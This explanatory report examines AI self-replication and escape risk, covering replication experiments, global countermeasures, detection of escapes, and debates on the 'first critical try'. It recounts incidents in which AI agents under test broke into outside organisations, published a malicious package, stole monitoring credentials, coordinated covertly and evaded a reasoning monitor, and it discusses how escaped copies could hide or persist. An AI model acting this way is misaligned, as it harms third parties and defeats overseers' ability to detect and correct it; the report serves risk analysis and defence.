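Anthropic and OpenAI both gave autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies over roughly the same period. Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it into a research category that does not hold up a release. Both companies made these changes before Air and colleagues published their results.

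### Tests of the whole sequence

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, published what they believe is the first demonstration of a model breaking into a computer and copying itself there in full. They instructed each model to break into a target computer, transfer a model's weights and supporting software, and start the copy. They counted a run as successful if the copy answered requests.

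The researchers built the targets, each with one easy flaw and no further defences. The models were following an instruction, so the tests measured their ability to spread, not their inclination to do so. The table gives results for the first target. Some models refused in many runs, so the last column, calculated from the published counts, includes refusals as failures.

| Model | Weights copied | Success when the model did not refuse | Success in all runs |
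|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 16% | 14% |
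| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% | 72% |

Refusals offer little protection against an agent that already intends to spread, because it would not refuse its own plan. They also do little to stop a determined person, who could get around them by rewording the task, as Air and colleagues found, or train them out of an open-weight model. The rates without refusals are therefore the better guide to what an escaped model could do.

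The samples were small. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, which is consistent with a true rate of about 22 to 47 per cent. But Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 2 of 36 runs and Opus 4.6 in 29 of 36, a difference much too large to be chance.

Opus 4.6 has the highest rate in the table, but it was copying the larger Qwen model, not itself. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their tested models on their own systems, so the researchers supplied Qwen's weights instead. Any further spread would have depended on the Qwen copy, which is less capable than Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.6 to replicate itself, it or somebody else would first have to get its weights out of Anthropic.

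Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. They started the larger Qwen model from a computer on which an earlier run had succeeded, and it reached a second target in 9 per cent of runs. From there it reached a third in 6 per cent. The chance of a chain of three with one attempt at each stage is then

0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in 1,000. By the formula for R, a model with a 6 per cent success rate needs about 17 attempts to leave one successor on average. A model with a 33 per cent rate needs about three.

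In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a computer in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and the copies then spread to Finland and then India. Each machine had a different flaw, and no human intervened. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and then the researchers ended the experiment. This proves that such a chain is possible, but one completed chain is not enough to estimate how often one would succeed.

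### Would it work against real computers?

The planted flaws made the first stage far easier than usual, and Air and colleagues acknowledge that real systems have layers of defence that theirs lacked. They also gave the agent its target's address, which an escaped model would have to find for itself. They did not test whether the agent could find machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough, which they think is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

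Agents can defeat some real defences, however. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, another model from 2026, escaped its restricted environment by finding and exploiting real flaws, but it did not copy any weights. Nobody has yet shown a model breaking into an ordinary, defended computer and installing itself there, although there is now evidence for each step separately.

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports two further objections. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. Large models also need far more computing power than an ordinary computer worm, a small program that spreads by itself. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said this need currently prevents something as powerful as Mythos from replicating itself. He expected criminals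 to use AI agents for familiar kinds of attack long before a leading model moved freely across the internet.

The objection that network traffic would reveal a model copying itself depends on somebody monitoring that traffic. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in 16 minutes. A bank might notice the transfer, but a company that routinely moves AI models between servers might not. The objection is also weaker if the agent rents its next computer, because cloud customers upload large files all the time.

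The hardware objection is stronger. In these tests, the larger Qwen model ran on two specialised processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A one-terabyte model would need at least 13 such processors just to hold its weights. Few servers reachable from the internet have even one suitable processor, as Air and colleagues concede. If a leading model escaped, there might therefore be very few servers it could run on, and defenders could concentrate on watching those.

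Hardware requirements protect people only while dangerous abilities require a large model. Qwen3.6-27B is less than a quarter of the size of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and needs one processor instead of two, yet it had a higher success rate. An escaped model might also set up a smaller model to replace itself, or train one to imitate it. These successors would be less capable but could run in many more places.

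Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes the newsletter *Import AI*, describes another prototype, a computer virus from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the company ServiceNow. The virus uses openly available AI models to choose how to spread. It runs them on the machines it has taken over, so once it is running, it does not depend on a server that its makers or the police could switch off.

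### Small models on household devices

In October 2026 Anthropic published a study of whether a model could run without data-centre processors. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, a Reuters report, explains that the company chose household and office gadgets such as television boxes and smart appliances because their security is typically poor. These devices also have little computing power, so the researchers concentrated on small models. With a common form of compression that stores each parameter in half a byte, a model with nine billion parameters takes up about 4.5 gigabytes. That is less than one two-hundredth of the size of the top open models.

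The researchers tested whether models could find vulnerable devices, copy themselves there and continue without human help. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters managed many individual steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. In simplified tests with some security obstacles removed, GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that did so, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*.

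Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that in another experiment, a model with nine billion parameters worked out how to run on eight of nine types of device. In a separate test, 15 cheap Android television boxes together ran one model, though slowly. An ordinary worm works only on the devices its author prepared it for, so a model that can adapt to unfamiliar devices could spread to more types of them.

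Copies can also learn from notes left by earlier copies. In one test, the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B instances that read their predecessors' notes rose from 45 to 84 per cent by the fifth generation, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. A population that improves this way could raise its R without anyone retraining the model, so R might rise above 1 again after defenders had brought it below 1.

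Anthropic expects such a population to grow slowly at first. Digital Trends reports that the number of copies would double in roughly a day, while Gulf News reports that doubling would take days. One copy would become about 1,000 in ten days if the number doubled daily, or in a month if it doubled every three days. Either rate would leave defenders more time than the Palisade demonstration, in which each step took less than an hour, but the slower spread would also be easier to miss.

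There are many insecure devices. Cybernews mentions Kimwolf, a network of more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices in 2025. If each copy of an escaped model needed 15 devices, such a network could hold 120,000 copies. Criminals built Kimwolf without self-replicating AI, and Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. Authorities have fought hijacked networks for many years, often by seizing the servers that send them orders, but a network of AI models that make their own decisions would not need such servers.

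It is unclear whether Anthropic's replicators had reached that stage. Critics quoted in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) object that the model in control ran on a separate computer, so the experiments did not show self-replication. This matters for shutdown because if thousands of hijacked devices all take instructions from a model on one server, switching off that server disables them all, whereas if each group of devices holds its own weights, the groups have to be shut down separately.

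Anthropic expects small models to be capable enough to replicate themselves by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. It thinks small replicators that carry their own weights "may be possible soon after". The forecast extends a trend in test results, and the tests were simpler than the real world. Anthropic also stressed that it had not shown a rogue system spreading across real household devices.

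Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the study an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes him and Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, who thought the possibility worth considering but said that nobody yet knows how likely it is. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in warning about the open-weight models that compete with them. Outsiders therefore have good reason to repeat the experiments, though this interest does not make the results wrong.

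A model small enough to run on television boxes would also be much weaker than the leading models of its day. It might commit fraud or disrupt services for years without threatening civilisation. Anthropic's researchers concluded that people should make it harder for such systems to spread and prepare for a world in which "they are here to stay". If they did stay, the failure would be irreversible but perhaps tolerable, like spam or ordinary computer viruses.

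### Countering a rogue AI worldwide

If a much more dangerous model had already spread around the world, governments might consider extreme measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, examines three. Vermeer chose options that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. His scenario assumes that the AI threatens people on a large scale, has access to key systems and can survive without human maintainers.

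| Option | How it would work | What it would damage | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high above the Earth | Electromagnetic pulses disable computers, communications and power supplies | Electricity and communications over huge areas, with a risk of nuclear retaliation | Buildings protect equipment, and the AI may have backups |
| Shutting down the internet | Copies can no longer spread or coordinate easily | Finance, public safety, traffic control, industry and military operations | The network has too many alternative routes, and existing copies keep running |
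| Releasing AI tools against it | One kind of tool competes for computing power and another removes the AI | Unpredictable, since people could lose control of the tools too | The tools are speculative and may be no match for the AI |

A single electromagnetic pulse is strong enough only over a fairly small area. If that area is about 100,000 square kilometres, covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Even then, nobody could be sure of the result without trying it. A metal-clad building without windows cuts the strength of the field about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The explosions would also look to other countries like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer adds that the attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt the people fighting it. An AI with shielded machines or good backups might recover before the power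 grid did.

The internet has no central off switch. Twelve organisations run the top level of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have headquarters in the United States. The US government could in theory order these nine to stop and ask its allies to stop the other three. Many other computers keep copies of their data, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also store the numerical addresses and avoid looking up names.

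Cutting physical connections would be more thorough but far harder. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Vermeer thinks disconnecting all of these in any useful time is physically impossible. But a small number of exchange points carry a disproportionate share of the traffic, so he thinks disabling the top 10 to 20 and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it. That would slow the AI's spread but would not remove it from any computer, and people would then have to organise the removal without the internet.

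The AI tools would do less collateral damage if they worked. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin," would be simple programs that multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. The other kind would search for the AI and delete it. Both would have to spread through computers around the world without the owners' permission, which is part of the problem they are meant to solve.

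Vermeer concludes that none of the three global measures is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. His conclusion is sound for the scenario he chose, but most escapes would not start that way. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or separating part of a network, because they lack global reach, but he says they would probably be better where responders can identify specific targets. Local measures may be enough early in an escape, when a large model occupies a handful of servers.

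Responders would also have to know what they were dealing with. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants playing senior American officials had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found that they needed to establish who or what was responsible before they could shape an international response. While officials worked out whether a foreign government was behind the attack, copies of the model could keep spreading.

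### How irreversible is an escape now?

In practice, nobody can recover a model's weights once they have escaped, whether the model is weak or dangerous, and no expected advance in security would change that.

Stopping the running copies looks more feasible at present, at least for the largest models. These models need expensive processors that are mostly in large data centres, and the operators can switch the processors off if they find the copy and are willing to cooperate. The models that have copied themselves in tests were smaller, and they succeeded against easy targets. No published result suggests that a leading model could keep a growing number of copies running against active defenders today. But if a hostile government ran the model in its own data centre, other countries could stop it only by persuasion or force.

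Several trends could make this worse. As models of a given ability become smaller and companies install more AI processors, more machines will be able to run a copy, so each copy will have more targets to try. Better hacking skills increase the chance of success at each target, and notes passed from copy to copy could have the same effect. An agent that could earn money would not have to break into machines, because it could rent them.

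People's dependence on AI and computer networks would also make a response more disruptive. A hospital could get through a local network shutdown if its staff could work on paper for a day. Otherwise, it would press the authorities to restore the network early, which would also reconnect the rogue copies.

Barnett recommends that governments keep track of AI processors, limit direct sales to small buyers and require new chips to confirm their location in order to work. These measures would leave an escaped model with fewer places to run, though they would not bring back any weights. They would do little about models that can run on a television box. Like every measure that depends on removing copies quickly, they would help only if somebody had noticed the escape.

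## Would anyone notice an escape?

The detection probability is the chance that somebody notices a failure in time to act on it. The best time to notice an escape is while the weights are leaving the developer's network. After that there is less evidence, and people outside the developer hold most of it.

### What the developer can still see

While a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can record the commands it runs, the files it moves and usually the reasoning it writes out. These logs cover only the developer's own network, so the last step of an escape they can record is the transfer of the weights. If nobody spots the transfer, any later evidence of the copy has to come from someone else, such as a cloud company, a bank or the owner of a hijacked machine.

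Copying also leaves the original in place, so copied weights are harder to notice than a missing laptop. The company still has the weights, and the model goes on answering customers as before.

An escaped system may also have reason to stay quiet. A thief who wants to use or sell a stolen model gains from secrecy, and a misaligned model that aimed to keep running would last longer if nobody looked for it. This motive is still conjecture for models. In the incidents of 2026, the agents made little effort to hide, yet developers were still slow to find out.

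### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

In 2026, AI agents being tested at Anthropic and OpenAI broke into the computers of outside organisations. These incidents show how long a developer can take to learn that its model has attacked somebody. They were not escapes, since no public evidence shows that any model's weights left a developer's control.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the public found out |
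|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August or early September | 9 September |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model break into three organisations | April at the earliest | 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |

In all four Anthropic cases, the model was doing a common security exercise in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases that the company found:

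- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in the Python language. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.
- The internal model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

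These attacks were noisy, yet the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed them. PyPI's automatic checks removed the malicious package, but this did not lead anyone to Anthropic. The company had the models' detailed records of their actions all along, but it took roughly three months to find the earliest case and about seven to find the one from January.

When AI agents attacked Hugging Face, the company itself noticed first. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first known action to the early hours of 9 July. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its customers, on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and its records cover 17,613 actions. On 16 July it announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, but it did not know whose they were.

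OpenAI did not know either. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI identified an attack on its own systems and began revoking stolen credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some Hugging Face credentials found in the investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were the attackers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that several days seem to have passed before anyone stopped the agents' activity on the open internet.

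OpenAI had some earlier clues. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials may be able to tamper with the records that would expose it. One lesson OpenAI lists is that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another.

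Anthropic states that Claude did not exfiltrate its own weights in any of the first three cases. It has given less detail about the fourth, which it provisionally considers no more severe than the others. Axios lists only credentials, internal data and code as taken from Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic began looking because OpenAI disclosed its case on 21 July. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and started to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July.

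According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had relied on AI agents to search the many transcripts quickly, and the agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across this set, which included the January incident, in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which was preparing an outside investigation.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent. One person would need around 380 working years to read those at five minutes each, so Claude reviewed them. It found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

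The search found all four known incidents, which is a useful check, but four is a small sample. A search with only a 50 per cent chance of finding each incident would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. The four were also alike, because the same outside partner had built all the tests involved. The first scan might have missed a different kind of failure, such as an unauthorised copy running inside the company, if the transcript showed no sign of internet access.

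An AI reviewer can also accept a bad explanation. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run has ended. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. Separate monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught such behaviour.

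Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July, the company attributed the attacks mainly to the faulty set-up, reasoning that the models believed they were in a simulation. It then re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and that it had acted recklessly.

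According to Anthropic, Claude did not try to hide evidence in any of the four incidents. In later questioning, however, Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. This is slight evidence that how a model describes its own conduct can depend on its audience, and developers should not count on a model to report its own escape.

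Encouragingly, Anthropic found three incidents within about a day of searching, which means much of the earlier delay came from nobody having looked. A developer can correct that for models on its own servers by routinely checking transcripts, but it would have no transcripts from an escaped copy.

METR has published a report on only one of the two companies' incidents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, covers the OpenAI case. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They studied how the agents had used a message board that OpenAI had not approved to coordinate the attack.

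METR's investigation of Anthropic's four hacking incidents had an initial term of eight weeks, which the two sides could extend. METR had published no findings from it by early December 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is separate from that investigation and covers AI's contribution to the company's research.

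### Unauthorised copies inside the company

A rogue deployment is a set of AI agents running without their developer's knowledge or permission. It may run on the developer's own computers. The developer is most likely to find one there, because the developer owns the machines and the logs.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether such a deployment was possible at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR considered whether agents had the means to start a rogue deployment, whether they might have a motive, and whether the companies' safeguards left them an opportunity.

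It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They lacked the means to make one robust enough to withstand serious security and monitoring measures. METR expected the possible robustness to increase substantially in the following months and tentatively planned to repeat the study in late 2026.

"Plausibly" here is a judgement about what agents could have done, and METR did not report any such deployment. The conclusion also depends on what the companies knew and disclosed. They could redact private information or withdraw without public notice, and METR acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. At least one relevant event was unknown to both METR and the companies, because Anthropic discovered only months after the assessment ended that Claude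 had broken into outside systems in January.

If METR was right about early 2026, the companies could still have caught a rogue deployment after failing to notice it at first, because a small and fragile deployment would probably not survive a determined search. That chance gets smaller as deployments become more robust, and largely disappears once a copy is running on somebody else's computers.

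### How long human intruders stay hidden

Computer security has a much longer record of human intruders. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates computer break-ins, measures "dwell time", the time between an intruder's arrival and discovery. In the cases it investigated, the median fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024. That year, it was 10 days when the victim found the intruder, 26 days when an outsider alerted the victim, and 5 days when the intruders revealed themselves, usually to demand a ransom.

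These figures leave out every intrusion that nobody has found, so the true delays may be longer. Criminals who demand a ransom also shorten the average, because they have to reveal themselves to get paid. An escaped model trying to persist would be more like a spy, with a reason to stay hidden. In 2020, hackers whom the United States government later linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds network software. Customers began installing the updates in March, and nobody exposed the operation until December.

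Even 11 days could be too long. If small self-replicating models doubled daily, the faster of the rates reported from Anthropic's study, one copy would become about 2,000 in that time.

### Could a large escape stay hidden?

An escape large enough to threaten a whole society might be difficult to hide. Each copy of a leading model needs many expensive processors, and somebody has to pay for them or lose the use of them. The copies would also have to act to cause harm, and their actions could give them away. Hugging Face noticed the attack on it, which reached dozens of servers, within days, while the victims in two of Anthropic's smaller cases did not notice at all. These cases are consistent with larger operations being easier to notice, but there are very few of them.

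Having more copies would also make the escaped model more likely to be noticed. Suppose that in any month there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody notices a given copy, and that these chances are independent. The chance that somebody notices at least one copy that month is then about 10 per cent with ten copies and above 99.99 per cent with 1,000. In practice it would be lower, because copies of one model are likely to hide in similar ways.

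People outside the AI companies could also watch for signs. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, asked whether the methods that investigators use with public information could detect AI systems operating outside human control. They interviewed 14 specialists from fields including computer security, arms control intelligence and human rights investigation, and identified 12 kinds of observable trace. The following four are the most relevant to an escape:

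| Trace | How feasible it is to monitor | How useful it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models for customers | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copying across computer infrastructure | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High |
| Conversations that users publish in which an AI system defies or manipulates them | High | High |
| Continuous activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low, because it is easy to imitate |

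The specialists had most confidence in detection through cloud companies. Leading models need a lot of computing power each time they reason through a problem, and a few cloud companies supply most of it. Bollinger and colleagues call this a chokepoint and consider it the most reliable place to detect an advanced agent. They also argue that stolen weights are becoming less important, because an agent can do a lot through ordinary paid access to a model.

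The chokepoint helps less if a model's weights escape. A provider can inspect the requests of an agent that pays for access to a model, but a copy that has its own weights doesn't have to send any. The copy still needs processors, so a cloud company might notice an unusual customer, but it would have to find one suspicious rental among a great many legitimate ones. If the copy runs on privately owned machines, outsiders can see even less. Bollinger and colleagues accept that public information cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that their methods remain untested against real cases because nobody has confirmed one.

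They also describe a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, assigned to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. An outage attracts attention immediately, but an escape that interrupted nothing would not, at least until the copy did something harmful.

The argument that a large escape would be conspicuous is therefore fairly strong for a big model that spreads over other people's data centres. It is weak if a government runs a stolen model in its own secure facility, a small model spreads through household devices whose owners never check them, or a copy sits unused on a disk. Even a conspicuous escape may start small and go unnoticed until it has grown. People may also see an attack without knowing where it came from, as Hugging Face did for a week.

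### How much reassurance does silence give?

No escape has come to light so far. The value of this as evidence depends on the detection probability, d. Suppose that, before considering the silence, someone thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that one escape has already happened. If it has, the chance of hearing nothing is 1 − d. If it has not, there is nothing to hear. Leaving aside false alarms, the chance that an escape has happened, given the silence, is

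0.05 × (1 − d) ÷ (0.05 × (1 − d) + 0.95).

The middle column of the table gives the result for several values of d. The last column gives 1/d, the average number of failures up to and including the first one that anyone finds.

| Detection probability | Chance that an escape has happened, given silence | Failures up to the first one found |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 20 |
| 20% | 4.0% | 5 |
| 50% | 2.6% | 2 |
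| 80% | 1.0% | 1.25 |
| 95% | 0.3% | 1.05 |

A lack of reported escapes is good evidence that none has happened if people would notice 19 in 20, but very weak evidence if they would notice only one in five.

The right value of d also depends on how recent the escape would be. Suppose that half of escapes were discovered within 11 days, as with the human intrusions in Mandiant's figures, and that the chance of discovery was the same each day. The detection probability would then be about 6 per cent after one day, 36 per cent after a week and 85 per cent after a month. A month with no escape detected would therefore be fairly good evidence that none happened at the start of the month, but little evidence that none happened yesterday.

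Waiting longer does not help with escapes that nobody can notice. If a fifth of possible escapes are of that kind, d cannot exceed 80 per cent. The chance in the example then stays at or above 1 per cent, however long we go without noticing an escape.

Developers can measure part of d by staging harmless imitations of a failure and counting how many their monitors catch. If the monitors catch 19 out of 20, the best estimate of the detection rate is 95 per cent, but the true rate could be as low as about 75 per cent. These drills only measure detection inside the developer's network, not whether a cloud provider or a bank would recognise a copy that had already escaped.

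If detection is unlikely, the first failure anyone finds is also probably not the first that happened. When each failure has a 20 per cent chance of being detected, an average of four go unnoticed before one is found, and there is an 11 per cent chance that ten in a row would all go unnoticed. If the failures are recoverable, the developer can repair the flaw when it finds one, and the damage from the earlier ones is limited. But if they are escapes, an average of four models are already running elsewhere by the time the developer learns that its defences have failed.

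## Can smaller failures teach developers enough in time?

Developers have to learn from smaller failures rather than from an escape, and early enough to fix the cause before a model does something irreversible. Researchers disagree about how far this can work, and the incidents of 2026 provide some evidence.

### The first critical try

In 2022, Yudkowsky argued that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". He meant the first time anyone runs an AI system at a dangerous level of intelligence, where a misaligned system would kill everyone and nobody could try again. One of his examples of that level was a system that could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on hacked machines. He expected that, with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

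He accepted that people can learn from weaker systems first, but he gave two reasons to expect that this won't be enough. First, safe training has to take place below the dangerous level, so good behaviour must carry over to untested conditions. Second, some problems may appear only in very capable systems, such as a model behaving well to deceive its developers. To study these problems early, developers would have to predict them, reproduce them in weaker models and find solutions that still work on stronger ones.

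Yudkowsky returned to the argument on 4 May 2026 in his post *Irretrievability*, which compares AI with space probes and wars. The Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years and could receive software updates by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent a battery update that accidentally overwrote the software for pointing its antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and the engineers never regained contact. An AI's escape would likewise take away its developer's means of correcting mistakes.

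The post's other space example is Mars Observer, which lost contact with Earth in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Its engineers had experience with earlier probes and understood the physics well. The best explanation is that propellant vapours leaked past a valve, built up over 11 months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions.

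### Three separate claims

People often run together three claims about the first critical try:

1. Failure is final, because nobody gets a second attempt.
2. People can learn nothing useful beforehand.
3. What people learn beforehand will not carry over well enough to the critical case.

Yudkowsky asserts the first and third claims. He rejects the second and complains that critics keep attributing it to him. Some critics reply that his wording contributes to the confusion.

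The first claim can be true even when failure is very unlikely. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, points out that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, since the water might contain a deadly poison, but poison is so unlikely that there is no cause for worry. He also notes that people sometimes succeed at difficult things the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the third claim, and it is a matter of degree.

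### Learning from weaker systems

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepted Yudkowsky's first claim and denied the second. He argued that researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures to study, open theoretical questions to work on, and standards for understanding what happens inside an AI model that they could not yet meet.

He also disputed the third claim, arguing that developers do not have to leap from weak systems to strong ones because they can keep training for alignment as capability gradually rises. He thought they could also study deception in advance. If they failed to solve it, the later problems would hardly matter, and if they succeeded, they could then study those problems.

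Gradual training makes each step smaller, but a small step in general ability can still greatly change what a model can do. In the replication tests by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 rarely succeeded, while Opus 4.6, released three months later, usually did. A developer who had studied only Opus 4.5 would have had little evidence about how a model behaves when it can usually succeed.

Sam Marks, then a mathematics student moving into alignment research, agreed that Yudkowsky's framing played down trial and error. He suggested that models may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. Apollo's tests of o1 are consistent with this, since the testers could see the model trying to copy itself. However, training away the attempts a developer can see may leave hidden ones in place.

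Christiano thought that needing to succeed on the first critical try made the institutional problem "vastly harder" but had less effect on the scientific one. He argued that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it until it is too late. Marks was more hopeful because companies may be unable to sell many products without progress on alignment. For example, nobody could use an AI-controlled power grid that kept doing unsafe things.

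### Does there have to be a critical try?

A commenter on an online forum distinguished two meanings of having only "one try" at AI. The first is that everyone will die if the first general AI system is misaligned. The commenter thought this was wrong, since existing systems are already fairly general and far too weak to overpower humanity. The second is that people cannot reverse the widespread use of AI. The commenter accepted this but argued that it is also true of electricity and the internet, and so does little to justify any particular policy.

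Neither meaning quite matches Yudkowsky's, because he defined the critical try by how dangerous a system is, not how general it is. The commenter suggested calling such a system the "last try", which does not contradict the first claim. More importantly, the commenter denies the third claim, predicting many attempts to align weaker systems, each of which adds evidence about the next.

Carlsmith asked when AI systems would first be able to take control from humanity if they tried. He called this ability a decisive strategic advantage and described four ways AI systems could have it.

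| Kind of advantage | What AI systems would have to do | Can people prevent it from arising? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent takes over without help from others | Plausibly, by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to any single agent |
| Coordination | Several agents take over together | This is harder, because people may need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power at about the same time without a joint plan | This is harder still, because stopping them from communicating is not enough |
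| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power separately over a long period | This is easier than the short-term case, because people have time to correct each failure |

Each kind of advantage has its own first critical try, which is the first time AI systems have that advantage. People may not recognise the moment, and even if the first try goes well, more tries may follow with more powerful systems. Carlsmith accepts that failure at that point would be final, but he denies that a single agent must ever reach that position, and he recommends working to prevent it.

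An escape is not necessarily a critical failure on this account. In Carlsmith's example of the correlated cases, one agent escapes and copies itself across server farms in one country, and another later does the same elsewhere. People could learn from the first escape if they noticed it and contained the running copies. Otherwise, each later escape would add to the number of models outside anyone's control.

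### Catching misalignment and trying again

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* sets out a procedure for learning from failure. The developer trains a model and audits it in several largely independent ways, including examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, returns to an earlier stage of training and tries again. Once a model passes, the developer releases it but keeps monitoring it, and restarts the process if a serious warning sign appears.

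The strategy assumes that this loop will end after reasonably few attempts and that a model which passes is very likely to be aligned. Under these assumptions, the third claim does not hold for early systems with roughly human-level abilities. In the essay's view, some known technique will probably reveal a dangerously misaligned model before it does unrecoverable harm, but both assumptions will probably start to fail for systems that reason far better than humans.

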